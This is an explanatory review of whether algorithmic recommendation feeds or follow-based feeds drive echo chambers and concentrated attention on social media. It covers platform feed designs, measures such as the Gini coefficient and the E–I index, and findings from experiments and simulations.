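# Recommendation Feeds and Following Feeds as Causes of Echo Chambers on Social Media

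## How feeds choose posts, and how echo chambers and concentrated attention are measured

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a platform shows a user. Some feeds contain only posts from accounts the user follows, while others contain posts that an algorithm picks from the whole platform. Most large platforms now mix the two. Users can read only a small fraction of what other people post, so the way a feed selects posts largely determines what each user reads.

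Critics say these rules cause two problems. The first is echo chambers, where users see mostly opinions like their own. (An echo chamber caused by algorithmic personalization is also called a "filter bubble".) The second is concentrated attention, where a few large accounts get most of the views and other users' posts reach almost nobody. A feed can have either problem without the other, so each needs its own measure, although public debate tends to treat them as one.

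### The candidate pool and the ranking

To build any feed, a platform first gathers a candidate pool, the set of posts that could appear, then ranks those posts and shows the user the top ones. Even a feed that lists the latest posts from followed accounts works this way. Its pool is whatever those accounts have posted, and the platform ranks those posts from newest to oldest.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophy article about recommendation algorithms, uses a description by the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray of how large platforms choose posts in four stages. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking gives each of the 500 a score. Re-ranking then compares the posts with one another and, for instance, spaces out one author's posts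 if they fill all the top places.

The score usually reflects engagement, that is, how likely the user is to like, share, answer or dwell on the post. Brown reproduces a simplified formula:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for an estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers. The weights are illustrative, but an example shows how much they affect the ranking. A friend's holiday photo might have a 30% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and no chance of a share, while a political complaint has a 10% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a comment and a 5% chance of a share. Without dwell time and the penalties, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 and the complaint scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.90. The complaint ranks higher, although the user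 is three times as likely to like the photo.

X, formerly Twitter, has published some of the code for a system of this kind. According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, a store called Thunder supplies its For You feed with posts from accounts the user follows (in-network posts), and a search system called Phoenix supplies posts from accounts the user does not follow (out-of-network posts). Phoenix turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A single ranking model, a neural network adapted from the chatbot model Grok, then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on a post from either source. A higher probability of a like or repost raises the post's score, and a higher probability of a block, mute or report lowers it. X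 then lowers the scores for authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of out-of-network posts.

Outsiders cannot tell from X's published code which posts the feed favours, because in the newer version a trained model selects them. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann called the release "less transparent than one might initially assume". Wiedemann noted that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for posts by X's owner, Elon Musk.

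An older way of finding posts by strangers is collaborative filtering, which recommends posts that users with similar histories liked. If Ana and Ben have liked the same twenty posts and Ben then likes another, the system recommends it to Ana, even if she doesn't follow Ben and has never heard of him.

### Four designs

Different combinations of pool and ranking rule give the four designs that matter for both charges.

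| Design | Candidate pool | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Following feed, newest first | Posts and reposts by followed accounts | Time |
| Ranked following feed | Posts and reposts by followed accounts | Predicted engagement or another score |
| Mixed feed | Followed accounts plus posts from the rest of the platform | Usually a score |
| Pure recommendation feed | The whole platform, regardless of who follows whom | A score |

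"Following feed" on its own normally means the newest-first kind. "Recommendation feed" covers both the mixed and the pure kind, because in both an algorithm can show posts from accounts the user does not follow.

Researchers' labels do not always match these designs. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, compared six feed rules on a simulated network of 1,000 users. Three of the rules draw on the whole platform and order posts by time, popularity or collaborative filtering. The other three give priority to followed accounts. One of these, "Follower-Reverse-Chronological", is a mixed feed, although its name suggests a following feed. Followed accounts fill at most 60% of its slots, and the newest posts from the whole platform fill the rest.

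In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) also simulated a small platform, with language models playing American voters. Each simulated user sees ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from elsewhere. Their "chronological" condition still includes the five outside posts, but shows them in time order. Neither simulation contains a feed confined to followed accounts, which limits what either can show about such a feed.

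### Two meanings of "follower-based"

People use "follower-based" both for a feed that draws its posts from accounts the user follows and for one that favours authors with many followers. The first meaning concerns the candidate pool, and the second concerns the ranking. A newest-first following feed ignores follower counts, so a post from a cousin with 40 followers appears above an earlier post from a footballer with 40 million. A recommendation feed could instead ignore whom the user follows and show the footballer's posts to everyone.

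Large accounts still do well in following feeds because each post enters the candidate pool of every follower. One post from an author with 1,000 followers enters 1,000 pools, compared with ten for an author with ten followers. The larger author therefore has a hundred times the potential audience, even though the ranking gives neither an advantage. Inequality in follower counts leads more or less directly to inequality of exposure.

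Large accounts can also have an advantage in recommendation feeds. TikTok (2023) states that neither an account's follower count nor the success of its earlier videos is a direct factor in its recommendation system, but acknowledges that a video from an account with more followers will probably get more views because the account has built up a larger base. Determining which design favors large accounts more therefore requires counting exposures, because the label "follower-based" is not enough to tell.

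### Reposts

A following feed can include posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, because followed accounts repost them. If Ana follows Ben, and Ben reposts Cara, whom Ana doesn't follow, Cara's post enters Ana's candidate pool. X's Thunder store, for example, keeps both reposts and original posts by followed accounts. Cara's post is in-network if classified by who reposted it, but out-of-network if classified by who wrote it.

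The measured share of friends' posts in a feed can depend on whether reshared posts are counted. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling on the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that fewer than 15% of the posts users see in Facebook's feed are original posts from friends. Another exhibit in the case gave a figure of 25%, which the court thought might be higher because it included posts that friends had reshared.

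Reposts bring new authors into Ana's following feed, but the people she follows choose which ones. People tend to connect with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. If the people Ana follows share her politics, the new authors they repost may well do so too.

### From time order to recommendation

In the 2010s, according to the court, people who opened Facebook or Instagram saw mainly posts from friends. Instagram and Twitter both introduced ranked feeds in 2016. Meta's reason, according to its *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, was that most people could no longer see everything, or even all the posts they cared about. TikTok reached the United States in 2018 with a main feed of videos chosen by algorithm, mostly from strangers, and Meta responded with Reels, its own short recommended videos, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. The court also found that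 old friend lists had become outdated and that users were posting less in public, so Meta was running short of friends' posts to show. Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) said that 57% of the posts people saw on Facebook still came from family and friends. A year later, Fortune (2022) reported that about 15% of the content in Facebook and Instagram feeds was recommended and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, planned to double that share by the end of 2023. Twitter had also made its algorithmic For You tab the default, but it stopped doing so in January 2023 after users objected, according to Fortune (2023).

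### The main platforms in 2026

X has since gone back to that default. According to Social Media Today, its app opens on For You, a mixed feed, even for people who last closed it on the Following tab. Since late 2025, the Following tab has also been a ranked feed, ordered by Grok unless the user chooses time order. PiunikaWeb (2026) tested several of X's phone apps early that year and found that the sorting option disappeared when it switched to an account without a paid subscription, though the option remained on the web. This was one outlet's check of a changing product, but it is a reason not to treat "Following" on X as a synonym for "chronological". X's documentation gives no figure for the share of For You posts that come from accounts the user does not follow.

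Facebook's main Feed is also mixed, and two separate systems fill it. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, one system gathers posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, cuts them to about 500 with a lightweight model, predicts how the user will respond to each, and orders them by score. The other selects suggested posts from a portion of the public content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. The Following option shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

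Facebook has the best recent figures of any platform. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which covers the United States and excludes ads, recommended posts from sources the user had no connection to made up 36.6% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 39.0% in the first. Friends supplied 20.2%, groups 14.6%, and accounts that users follow publicly 14.8%. Meta attributes the other 13.8% to minor products and logging discrepancies. Under the rules in the report's companion guide, Meta counts a post that fits several categories in the first one that applies on a list starting with recommended content, so the recommended share is more likely too high than too low.

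By Meta's count, connected posts are still the larger group in Facebook's Feed, which conflicts with the court's statement that feeds once full of friends' posts "now mostly display unconnected content". The court drew on figures from January 2025, and much of the change it described concerns time spent on Reels, some of which people watch outside the Feed. Friends' posts have lost share, mainly to recommended posts. Connected posts stay ahead only because groups and publicly followed accounts, which also count as connected, supply another 29.4% of views.

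Instagram works in much the same way as Facebook. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes how the app first narrows posts from followed accounts to roughly 700, then scores about 500 in the final stage. A second system, described in Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, adds suggested posts from public content. The Following option also shows the newest posts first and leaves out recommendations. The best available figure for the recommended share comes from April 2024, when Zuckerberg said that AI recommended half of what people saw on the app, as cited in Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in Instagram*. The share has probably risen since. The court found that the share of time Americans spent on Instagram's Reels, all of them out-of-network, more than tripled in the two years to January 2025.

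TikTok comes closest to a pure recommendation feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that its For You page is the home screen and starts with implicit signals, such as how long a new user watches a video, whereas other services start by having users choose whom to follow. TikTok scores videos by how likely the user is to interact with them, based partly on what users with similar histories did. A separate Following page shows only content from followed accounts (Pew Research Center, 2024), but the court found that people spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on For You. TikTok's American feed may be diverging from the company's older descriptions of it. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a new US joint venture would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data.

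Bluesky and Mastodon, two smaller networks modelled on early Twitter, stay closest to the newest-first following feed. Mastodon's home timeline shows posts and reposts from followed accounts in chronological order, and its recommended share is zero by design. Bluesky has the same kind of Following feed and an algorithmic feed called Discover, and users can add feeds built by other people. A Bluesky user may therefore be using any of the four designs, depending on the tab.

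### Measuring concentrated attention

The usual measure of attention concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It runs from 0, when everyone receives the same, to nearly 1, when one account takes everything. For n creators, where creator i receives xᵢ exposures and the average is x̄:

G = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ) / ( 2 n² x̄ )

The measure is the sum of the gaps between every pair of creators, divided by a number that puts the result on a common scale.

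Suppose five creators share 20 exposures. The average is 4, so the denominator is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200. If the creators receive 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 exposures, the gaps between the ten pairs add up to 20. The formula counts each pair twice, so G = 40/200 = 0.20. If they receive 0, 1, 1, 2 and 16, the gaps add up to 66 and G = 132/200 = 0.66. The maximum for five creators is 0.80, when one of them has all 20 exposures. With a million creators, the maximum is practically 1.

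Interpreting a Gini coefficient requires knowing which accounts were included and what quantity was measured. Dropping the creator with no exposures from the second example lowers G from 0.66 to about 0.58, although the other creators' exposures are unchanged. Larooij and Törnberg report coefficients of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts on their simulated platform. Both indicate great inequality, but neither measures how often posts appeared on users' screens.

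Two other measures of attention turn up in the research:

- *Coverage* is the share of available posts, or of creators, that appear in at least one user's feed. It is four creators out of five in the lopsided example above, which shows that good coverage can go along with a high Gini coefficient.
- *Degree centralization* compares the follower graph, the network of who follows whom, with a star in which everybody follows one account; it is 1 for the star and 0 when all accounts have equally many followers.

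Coverage is hard to measure on a real platform because outsiders cannot see eligible posts that were never shown. Morini and colleagues give this as a reason for using a simulation.

### Measuring separated opinion

For separation between political camps, a common measure is the E–I index (external minus internal). Count the ties that cross from one group to the other, E, and the ties that stay inside a group, I:

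E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

A score of −1 means no ties cross between groups, 0 means half do, and +1 means all do. Larooij and Törnberg found an average of −0.84 in the follower graph of their simulated platform. Out of every 100 ties, that is about 8 between groups and 92 within them, since (8 − 92)/100 = −0.84.

The index makes no allowance for the size of the groups. With two equal camps and ties formed at random, it comes out near 0. If one camp has 80% of the users, random ties cross only 32% of the time, and the index stands at −0.36 with no homophily whatever. Two related measures correct for this:

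- *Partisan assortativity* is the correlation between the politics of the accounts at the two ends of a tie: 1 if like always follows like, 0 if people mix as chance would have it, and below 0 if they prefer the other side.
- *Modularity* is the share of ties that fall inside groups, minus the share one would expect if every account kept its number of ties but formed them at random.

A network can have high modularity without any political division, because researchers often let a computer find the groups from the ties themselves. For example, a network that splits neatly into gardeners and football fans would score high.

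All three describe ties, and a tie only gives a user the opportunity to see something. A user who follows only conservatives can still see progressive posts every day on a recommendation feed. Studies of feeds therefore also count exposures, for instance the share of political posts on a user's screen that come from the user's own side. To compare two feeds, they use an amplification ratio, which is how often a kind of content appears in the recommendation feed divided by how often it appears in the following feed. If right-wing posts make up 30% of the recommendation feed and 20% of the following feed, the ratio is 1.5. To measure how posts affect readers, surveys often use affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Someone who rates the two at 80 and 20 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" has a gap of 60.

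### A toy case that separates the two charges

Imagine a platform with ten users, five on the left and five on the right, all of whom can post.

In one version, each user follows the four other people on their own side and sees one post from each. Every account gets exactly four exposures, so attention is spread evenly and the Gini coefficient is 0. But no tie crosses between the sides, so the E–I index is −1 and the echo chamber is complete.

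Now suppose the users drop their existing follows, and nine of them follow only the tenth, who is left-wing. That user's account receives all the exposures, so the Gini coefficient rises to 0.90, the maximum for ten accounts. Four of the nine followers are on the left and five are on the right, so the E–I index is (5 − 4)/9, or about +0.11. Attention is as concentrated as it can be, but the two sides are not separated, because they read the same posts. Each follower still sees very little variety of opinion, and the four on the left see only their own side's posts. The E–I index does not capture this, which is a good reason to count what people see as well as whom they follow.

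Both faults can also occur together. If each side has a single star whom the other four follow, and the stars follow nobody, the Gini coefficient is 0.80 and the E–I index is again −1.

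## The case that recommendation algorithms create echo chambers

Complaints that personalization narrows what people see are older than most of today's recommendation feeds. Eli Pariser, a former director of the American campaign group MoveOn.org, named the idea in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes websites' new filters as "prediction engines" that use what a person has done and what similar people like to guess what that person will want next. Pariser argued that together these filters produce a "unique universe of information for each of us", which he called the filter bubble.

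Pariser accepted that people have always chosen news that suits them, but thought personalization was worse than a partisan newspaper or channel. Even a golf channel has other viewers, while a personalized page has an audience of one. Fox News viewers also chose to watch the channel and know which way it leans, whereas Google's users did not choose their filter and cannot see what it assumes about them. If they take a filtered page for a neutral one, they cannot allow for its slant.

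The best-known example comes from Pariser's own Facebook account. In a 2011 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser, who is liberal, described deliberately befriending conservatives and later noticing that they had vanished from the feed. Pariser attributed this to Facebook registering more clicks on progressive links. The complaint is about ranking, because the conservatives were still friends and a newest-first following feed would have kept showing their posts. In the interview, Pariser proposed adding an "Important" button beside "Like" so that Facebook could rank posts by both, rather than asking for a following feed.

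### The personalization loop

The filter bubble argument depends on a feedback loop. Suppose Ana, who is slightly left of centre, opens a recommendation feed with political posts of every kind and likes two that attack a right-wing minister. Collaborative filtering then fills part of her next feed with posts liked by people who also liked those two. Many of those people are further left than Ana, because people with strong views like and share more. Ana can react only to posts she sees, so her next likes come from a more left-wing selection, and the system uses them as further evidence of her taste. The system gets no data on the conservative posts she might have enjoyed, because it has stopped showing them.

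This outcome can occur without anyone at the platform wanting it. The loop also weakens Pariser's point about isolation. If the system fills Ana's feed with posts that similar users liked, those users see much the same posts, so she shares her bubble with many other people.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) presents a simple mathematical version of this argument. Each user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and the platform recommends posts that match it. Opinions above 0.5 climb steadily towards 1, and a small initial difference between two groups grows. If the platform occasionally recommends posts that differ from the user's opinion, opinions stay away from the extremes, but users engage less. The drift depends on the assumption that recommended posts change users' opinions, which is much of what critics and defenders of algorithms disagree about.

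Evidence from a real platform suggests that the learning step can magnify a small change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform in which a campaign changed at most one in 400 of the videos that users received. Total usage rose by about 2% during the campaign week and night-time usage by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The pattern suggests that the recommender itself had adapted. However, these figures measure how much people watched, not how varied the videos were.

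D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested the whole feedback loop on American volunteers. They first showed 432 people lists of ten news articles about the same event, in random order, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants were 1.09 times as likely to click an article for each place it moved up the list, so an article at the top was about twice as likely to be clicked as one at the bottom. They also favoured articles that matched their own politics. After clicking, about half of those at either political extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

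The researchers then let clicks reorder the lists. Each click added to an article's popularity score:

Points added = (1 if the reader belongs to the same political group, otherwise 1 − λ) × (1 + η if the reader also likes or shares, otherwise 1)

The parameter λ sets how much the ranking is personalized, and η sets how much engagement is rewarded. When both are 0, everyone sees one ranking based on clicks alone. When λ = 1 and η = 100, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each have their own ranking, and a click followed by a like counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared these two settings on 1,534 people, divided among 24 rankings that developed independently.

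In the shared ranking, centrist articles ranked 2.4 out of ten on average. In the personalized ranking for right-leaning readers, they fell to 5.5, while extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Left-leaning readers saw a similar but smaller change. On both sides, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. The loop therefore works on real people, at least in the laboratory. Active readers with extreme views push articles up the list, and more moderate readers on the same side then click them.

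The experiment changed personalization and the engagement reward together, so only the accompanying simulations can separate their effects, and they suggest that personalization matters more. Participants had also declared their politics, which a platform normally has to infer. The biggest gap for comparing recommendation feeds with following feeds is that nobody in the experiment used a following feed, since the neutral condition was a popularity ranking.

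### How ranking changes what people post

In the loop described so far, the supply of posts is fixed. In a November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and argues that it also changes the supply. Ranked feeds reward some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and over time the posts available to everyone change.

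A councillor might post a careful explanation of a housing plan one day and an insult aimed at the opposition the next. If the insult gets ten times the views, the councillor will probably write more insults, and rivals may copy the style. A year later, a resident who follows all of them would see more insults even after switching to a newest-first feed, because the politicians now post more of them.

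Some creators appear to behave this way. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which creators thought that algorithms favour provocative or controversial content and adjusted their work accordingly. They may have been wrong about the algorithms, but the belief still changed what they posted. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, also note that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback, even when inaccurate.

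Likes support the argument but also complicate it, because followers can like and repost provocative posts on a newest-first feed too. Critics of recommendation therefore need to show that ranking encourages provocative posts more strongly than followers do. Ranking also doesn't have to reward provocation. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which a platform can make attention depend on meeting a threshold. Able creators then put in just enough effort to reach it, and less able ones drop out.

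Clementson writes about misinformation, and extending the argument to echo chambers requires another step. A supply of angrier posts makes feeds angrier, but it makes them one-sided only if each camp sees its own side's angry posts. The supply-side argument therefore still depends on personalization, or on a following network that sorts posts the same way.

### Models in which users change whom they follow

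Recommendations can also affect the follower graph, because users discover accounts through recommendations and then follow them. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates this with 500 users who each follow 15 others and hold an opinion between −1 and 1. Users see posts from the accounts they follow plus up to ten recommended posts. Their opinions move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, and they ignore the rest. Occasionally, they unfollow an account they disagree with and follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

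Zhao and colleagues built three recommenders:

- The *random* recommender picks posts by anyone the user does not already follow.
- The *structure-based* recommender picks recent posts by the users who have the most neighbours in the network in common with the user.
- The *opinion-based* recommender picks posts whose opinions are closest to the user's own.

The random recommender served only as a baseline. In a side test of 100 runs per recommender, the structure-based recommender produced 60% more closed triads than the random one. A closed triad is a trio in which A follows B and C, and B follows C. More of these triads indicate a more tightly knit network. The other overall measures hardly differed. Users also split into two separate camps with random recommendations, so echo chambers can form in this model without personalization.

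The main comparison, over 1,024 combinations of settings, was between the opinion-based and structure-based recommenders. When users changed their opinions and their follows at similar rates, opinion-based recommendations tended to make the network separate first and opinions diverge afterwards. In runs that followed this order, users with the opinion-based recommender replaced disagreeing accounts 32% earlier, relative to the time the network took to settle, than users with the structure-based one. They also ended with 7% more closed triads, a small difference in the final network. Some results pointed the other way. In societies that eventually reached consensus, opinion-based recommendations tended to prevent highly polarized phases.

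Reposts had a larger effect. Without them, runs in which separation came first almost always ended in consensus, while with them a significant share ended in opposing camps. But following feeds carry reposts too. Every version of the simulation includes recommended posts, which are the only way to find new accounts to follow. The results therefore show how recommenders compare with one another, but not how they compare with a following feed.

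Other simulations partly support the critics. In *The echoes from social media*, Chueca Del Cerro (2026) varied the similarity of people's networks and the strength of filtering separately. Filtering mattered most when people started in random, diverse networks. When the simulation began with echo chambers already in place, filtering did not reliably sustain them.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) simulated 100 language-model agents debating remote work. Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, reached 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. However, the recommenders added extra posts to what the agents saw. When the researchers stopped each run at the same number of exposures, polarization with recommendations was 0.68 to 0.72. This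 comparison is fairer because a recommended post on a real screen takes the place of another post. The remaining difference is small compared with the variation of about 0.15 between runs.

Such simulations are also sensitive to their settings. In an example from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), lengthening the recommendation feed from five posts to ten raised the correlation between the opinions of interacting users from 0.247 to 0.277.

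### The Exposure–Engagement model

The most detailed model on the critics' side starts from real behaviour and includes a simulated chronological feed. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) studied Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They divided accounts into "leaders" (politicians, parties and news outlets) and the users who retweeted them. To compare one month with the next, they kept only users who retweeted in every month of a calendar year. This left 75 to 90 leaders and roughly 7,400 to 9,400 very active users at a time.

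The model has two stages. The exposure stage estimates how many posts a user views and how those views divide among the leaders. The engagement stage estimates how likely the user is to retweet each leader's posts after seeing them. Multiplying the results gives the expected number of retweets:

Expected retweets of a leader = posts viewed × share of views going to that leader × chance of a retweet per view

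Six parameters control these quantities, and the researchers fitted them afresh for each month.

| Parameter | What it controls | Typical fitted value | In the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Extra posts viewed per retweet made last month | Fairly stable | Unchanged |
| b | Posts that every user views by default | More variable | Unchanged |
| α | How much more the most similar users count than others | Above 1 | Infinite: only the user's own history counts |
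| β | How closely exposure follows the favourites of similar users | Below 1 | 0: all previously retweeted leaders count equally |
| γ | How much frequent posting raises a leader's visibility | Below 1 | 1: visibility is proportional to posting |
| δ | How strongly past retweeting predicts future retweeting | Below 1 | Unchanged |

The model sets the number of posts a user views at *a* times last month's retweets, plus *b*. It divides those views among leaders using a form of collaborative filtering. It scores the similarity of every pair of users from 0 to 1, according to whom they retweeted, and raises the score to the power α to get a weight. A similarity of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5 when α is 1 but only 0.125 when α is 3. A leader gets more of a user's views if other users with high weights gave that leader a large share of their retweets (adjusted by β) and if the leader posts often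 (adjusted by γ).

In the engagement stage, the chance of a retweet is the fraction of the leader's posts that the user retweeted last month, raised to the power δ. Someone who retweeted 3 of a newspaper's 30 posts has a 10% chance of retweeting the next one they see if δ is 1, or about 32% if δ is 0.5.

Pisani and colleagues compared their model with a simple one that predicts everyone will repeat last month's retweets exactly. Their model had a smaller error in 54 of 55 months, all except March 2020, when Italy's first Covid lockdown began. Across months, the simulated and real values correlated well for retweets per user (0.86) and for the variety of leaders each user retweeted (0.85), but less well for segregation (0.61). The simulated debate was also consistently somewhat more segregated than the real one, so changes from the simulated baseline are more trustworthy than the simulated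 levels.

The researchers simulated a chronological feed by changing α, β and γ as shown in the table. Users then see posts only from leaders they retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often each leader posts. If Ana retweeted a newspaper twenty times and a politician twice, and both post equally often, she now sees them equally often.

When all users were switched, segregation fell in every run, by 0.11 on average. Segregation is measured as the modularity of a network that links leaders whose posts the same people retweet, so a lower score means that groups of leaders share more of their audience. Attention diversity also rose in every run. It measures the fraction of leaders among whom a user effectively divides their retweets, and it rose by 0.012. With 75 to 90 leaders, that is about one more leader per user, although the model tends to underestimate such changes. Retweets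 fell by 1.5 per user per month, from an average of somewhere between 11 and 52, based on the dataset's monthly totals.

Pisani and colleagues compared the feed change with two attempts to change users' behaviour. Videos warning about manipulation techniques and prompts to think about accuracy left segregation essentially unchanged, but they applied only to untrustworthy sources, which made up 99 of the 583 leaders in the full dataset. The feed change applied to every leader.

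The model puts recommendation feeds at a built-in disadvantage. A user who did not retweet a leader last month cannot retweet that leader this month, so users can lose ties to leaders but never gain them. The simulated recommender shows people unfamiliar leaders, but those views can never lead to a retweet and so can never add to diversity. The model therefore excludes any gain from introducing people to new accounts, which is supposed to be the main benefit of recommendation.

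The simulated chronological feed is also only an approximation, because the researchers did not know whom users followed and inferred it from the previous month's retweets. A real following feed also includes accounts the user reads but never retweets. The improvement comes entirely from spreading attention more evenly over leaders the user already retweets, which is a narrower benefit than seeing posts from the other side. The data also did not record views, so the effect attributed to Twitter's recommender in the model may partly reflect whose posts users looked for themselves.

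Another simulation suggests that platforms could weaken echo chambers without giving up recommendation. Halving α and γ, which gives dissimilar users more influence and reduces the advantage of frequent posting, raised retweets by 3.8 per user. It also increased diversity and reduced segregation, but only by about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did.

### Whether experiments on individuals miss the effect

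Experiments that switched people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on their political polarization. Clementson argues, as do Pisani and colleagues, that such results leave open how the algorithm affects political debate across the whole platform. When researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, everyone else keeps the old one. Politicians still write for the algorithm, and the people whom the participants follow still repost what it shows them. The algorithm therefore influences what both groups in the experiment see, so comparing them cannot show what the debate would be like without it.

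Individual and collective measures of variety can even move in opposite directions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes a simulated online shop where recommendations led each customer to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total sales on fewer of them. A study that measured only individual customers would have missed this concentration.

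The argument is sound about the supply of posts, but the Exposure–Engagement model supports it only weakly. The model holds the leaders' posting fixed, and users do not influence one another within a month, so the fall in segregation comes from separate changes in what each user retweets. An ordinary experiment could detect those changes if it recorded whom participants retweeted as well as what they believed. Even with only 10% of users switched, segregation fell in 86% of the simulated runs.

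The theory also risks becoming impossible to test. If no result from individuals can count against it, its supporters need to name another result that would. Observational studies do not settle the matter. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, analysed two large American surveys paired with records of online activity and found no significant link between using any of four platforms and a declining ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against a strong direct effect on users. But Garrett also studied people who share one information environment, and someone can be well informed inside an echo chamber.

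A better test would assign whole communities to different feeds. D'Ignazi and colleagues did this on a small scale. Each of their 24 rankings developed from its own participants' clicks, so the researchers could compare entire rankings as well as individual readers. The equivalent on a real platform would be to change the feed for whole countries or language communities, leave it unchanged for others, and wait long enough for the people who post to adapt. There are few such communities to compare, and an election or a war in one of them could easily hide the feed's effect.

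## The case that following networks create echo chambers on their own

Opponents of the case against recommendation algorithms argue that a following feed is narrow before any algorithm ranks it, because people fill it with accounts they already like. Critics of the algorithms usually treat that feed as the neutral alternative. If 92 of the 100 accounts Ana follows share her politics, and all 100 post equally often, then 92 of every 100 posts in a newest-first feed come from accounts that share her politics. An algorithm could rank the other eight lower, but most of the narrowing happened when she chose which accounts to follow.

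The pool can also narrow over time, as Ana follows like-minded authors whom her contacts repost and unfollows the uncle whose posts annoy her. In *Social influence and unfollowing accelerate the emergence of echo chambers*, Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a simple model of such habits, in which shared posts change users' opinions and connections. According to an earlier summary of the model, *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers* (2019), even minimal influence and unfriending quickly split the network into like-minded communities. The model assumes that users drop people they disagree with, and it shows how little of this behaviour is needed to cause the split.

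The classic evidence from a real platform is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a 2015 study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook. It compared the news that users' friends shared with the news that appeared in users' feeds and the stories they clicked. Friend networks removed more of the other side's news than Facebook's ranking did, but not all of it, since people befriend relatives and colleagues as well as political allies. Facebook's feed then consisted mainly of friends' posts, so the study cannot show what recommending strangers' posts does.

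A literature review from the Royal Society concludes that search engines and social media generally make people's news slightly more diverse. It also reports an estimate that only 6–8% of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers, so most people's own choices do not seem to shut out other opinions either. These findings concern all the news a person sees, and someone who gets varied news overall may still have a one-sided feed.

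### A simulated platform with 500 users

In August 2025, Larooij and Törnberg tested whether echo chambers would form on a very simple platform. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to run 500 agents. Each agent had a persona with details such as age, income, religion and party, based on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. A language model added an occupation and hobbies, and the result served as the agent's profile.

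The simulation ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow another user. The language model made these decisions based on the relevant profiles and posts. The researchers repeated the simulation five times.

The follower graph split along party lines in every run. The E–I index ranged from −0.74 to −0.89, with an average of −0.84. Attention also became concentrated, with the top tenth of users having 75–80% of all followers and a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one run there was almost no correlation.

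Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to a loop between reposting and following. A repost introduces an author to new people, some of whom follow the author and see later posts. If users mostly repost their own side, authors gain followers mostly from their own side. This explanation is plausible and fits the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, where opposing camps rarely lasted without reposts. But Larooij and Törnberg never switched reposting off, so they did not test it directly.

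They did test six changes to the platform, including a "chronological" version:

| Measure | Base platform | Chronological version |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini coefficient, reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Average followers per user | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Preference for following one's own party | Strong | No weaker |
| Link between extremity and influence | Weak | Stronger |

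The change made attention much more equal but left the echo chambers intact. It also gave the most partisan users a larger advantage. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the timeline is neutral, but this is a guess.

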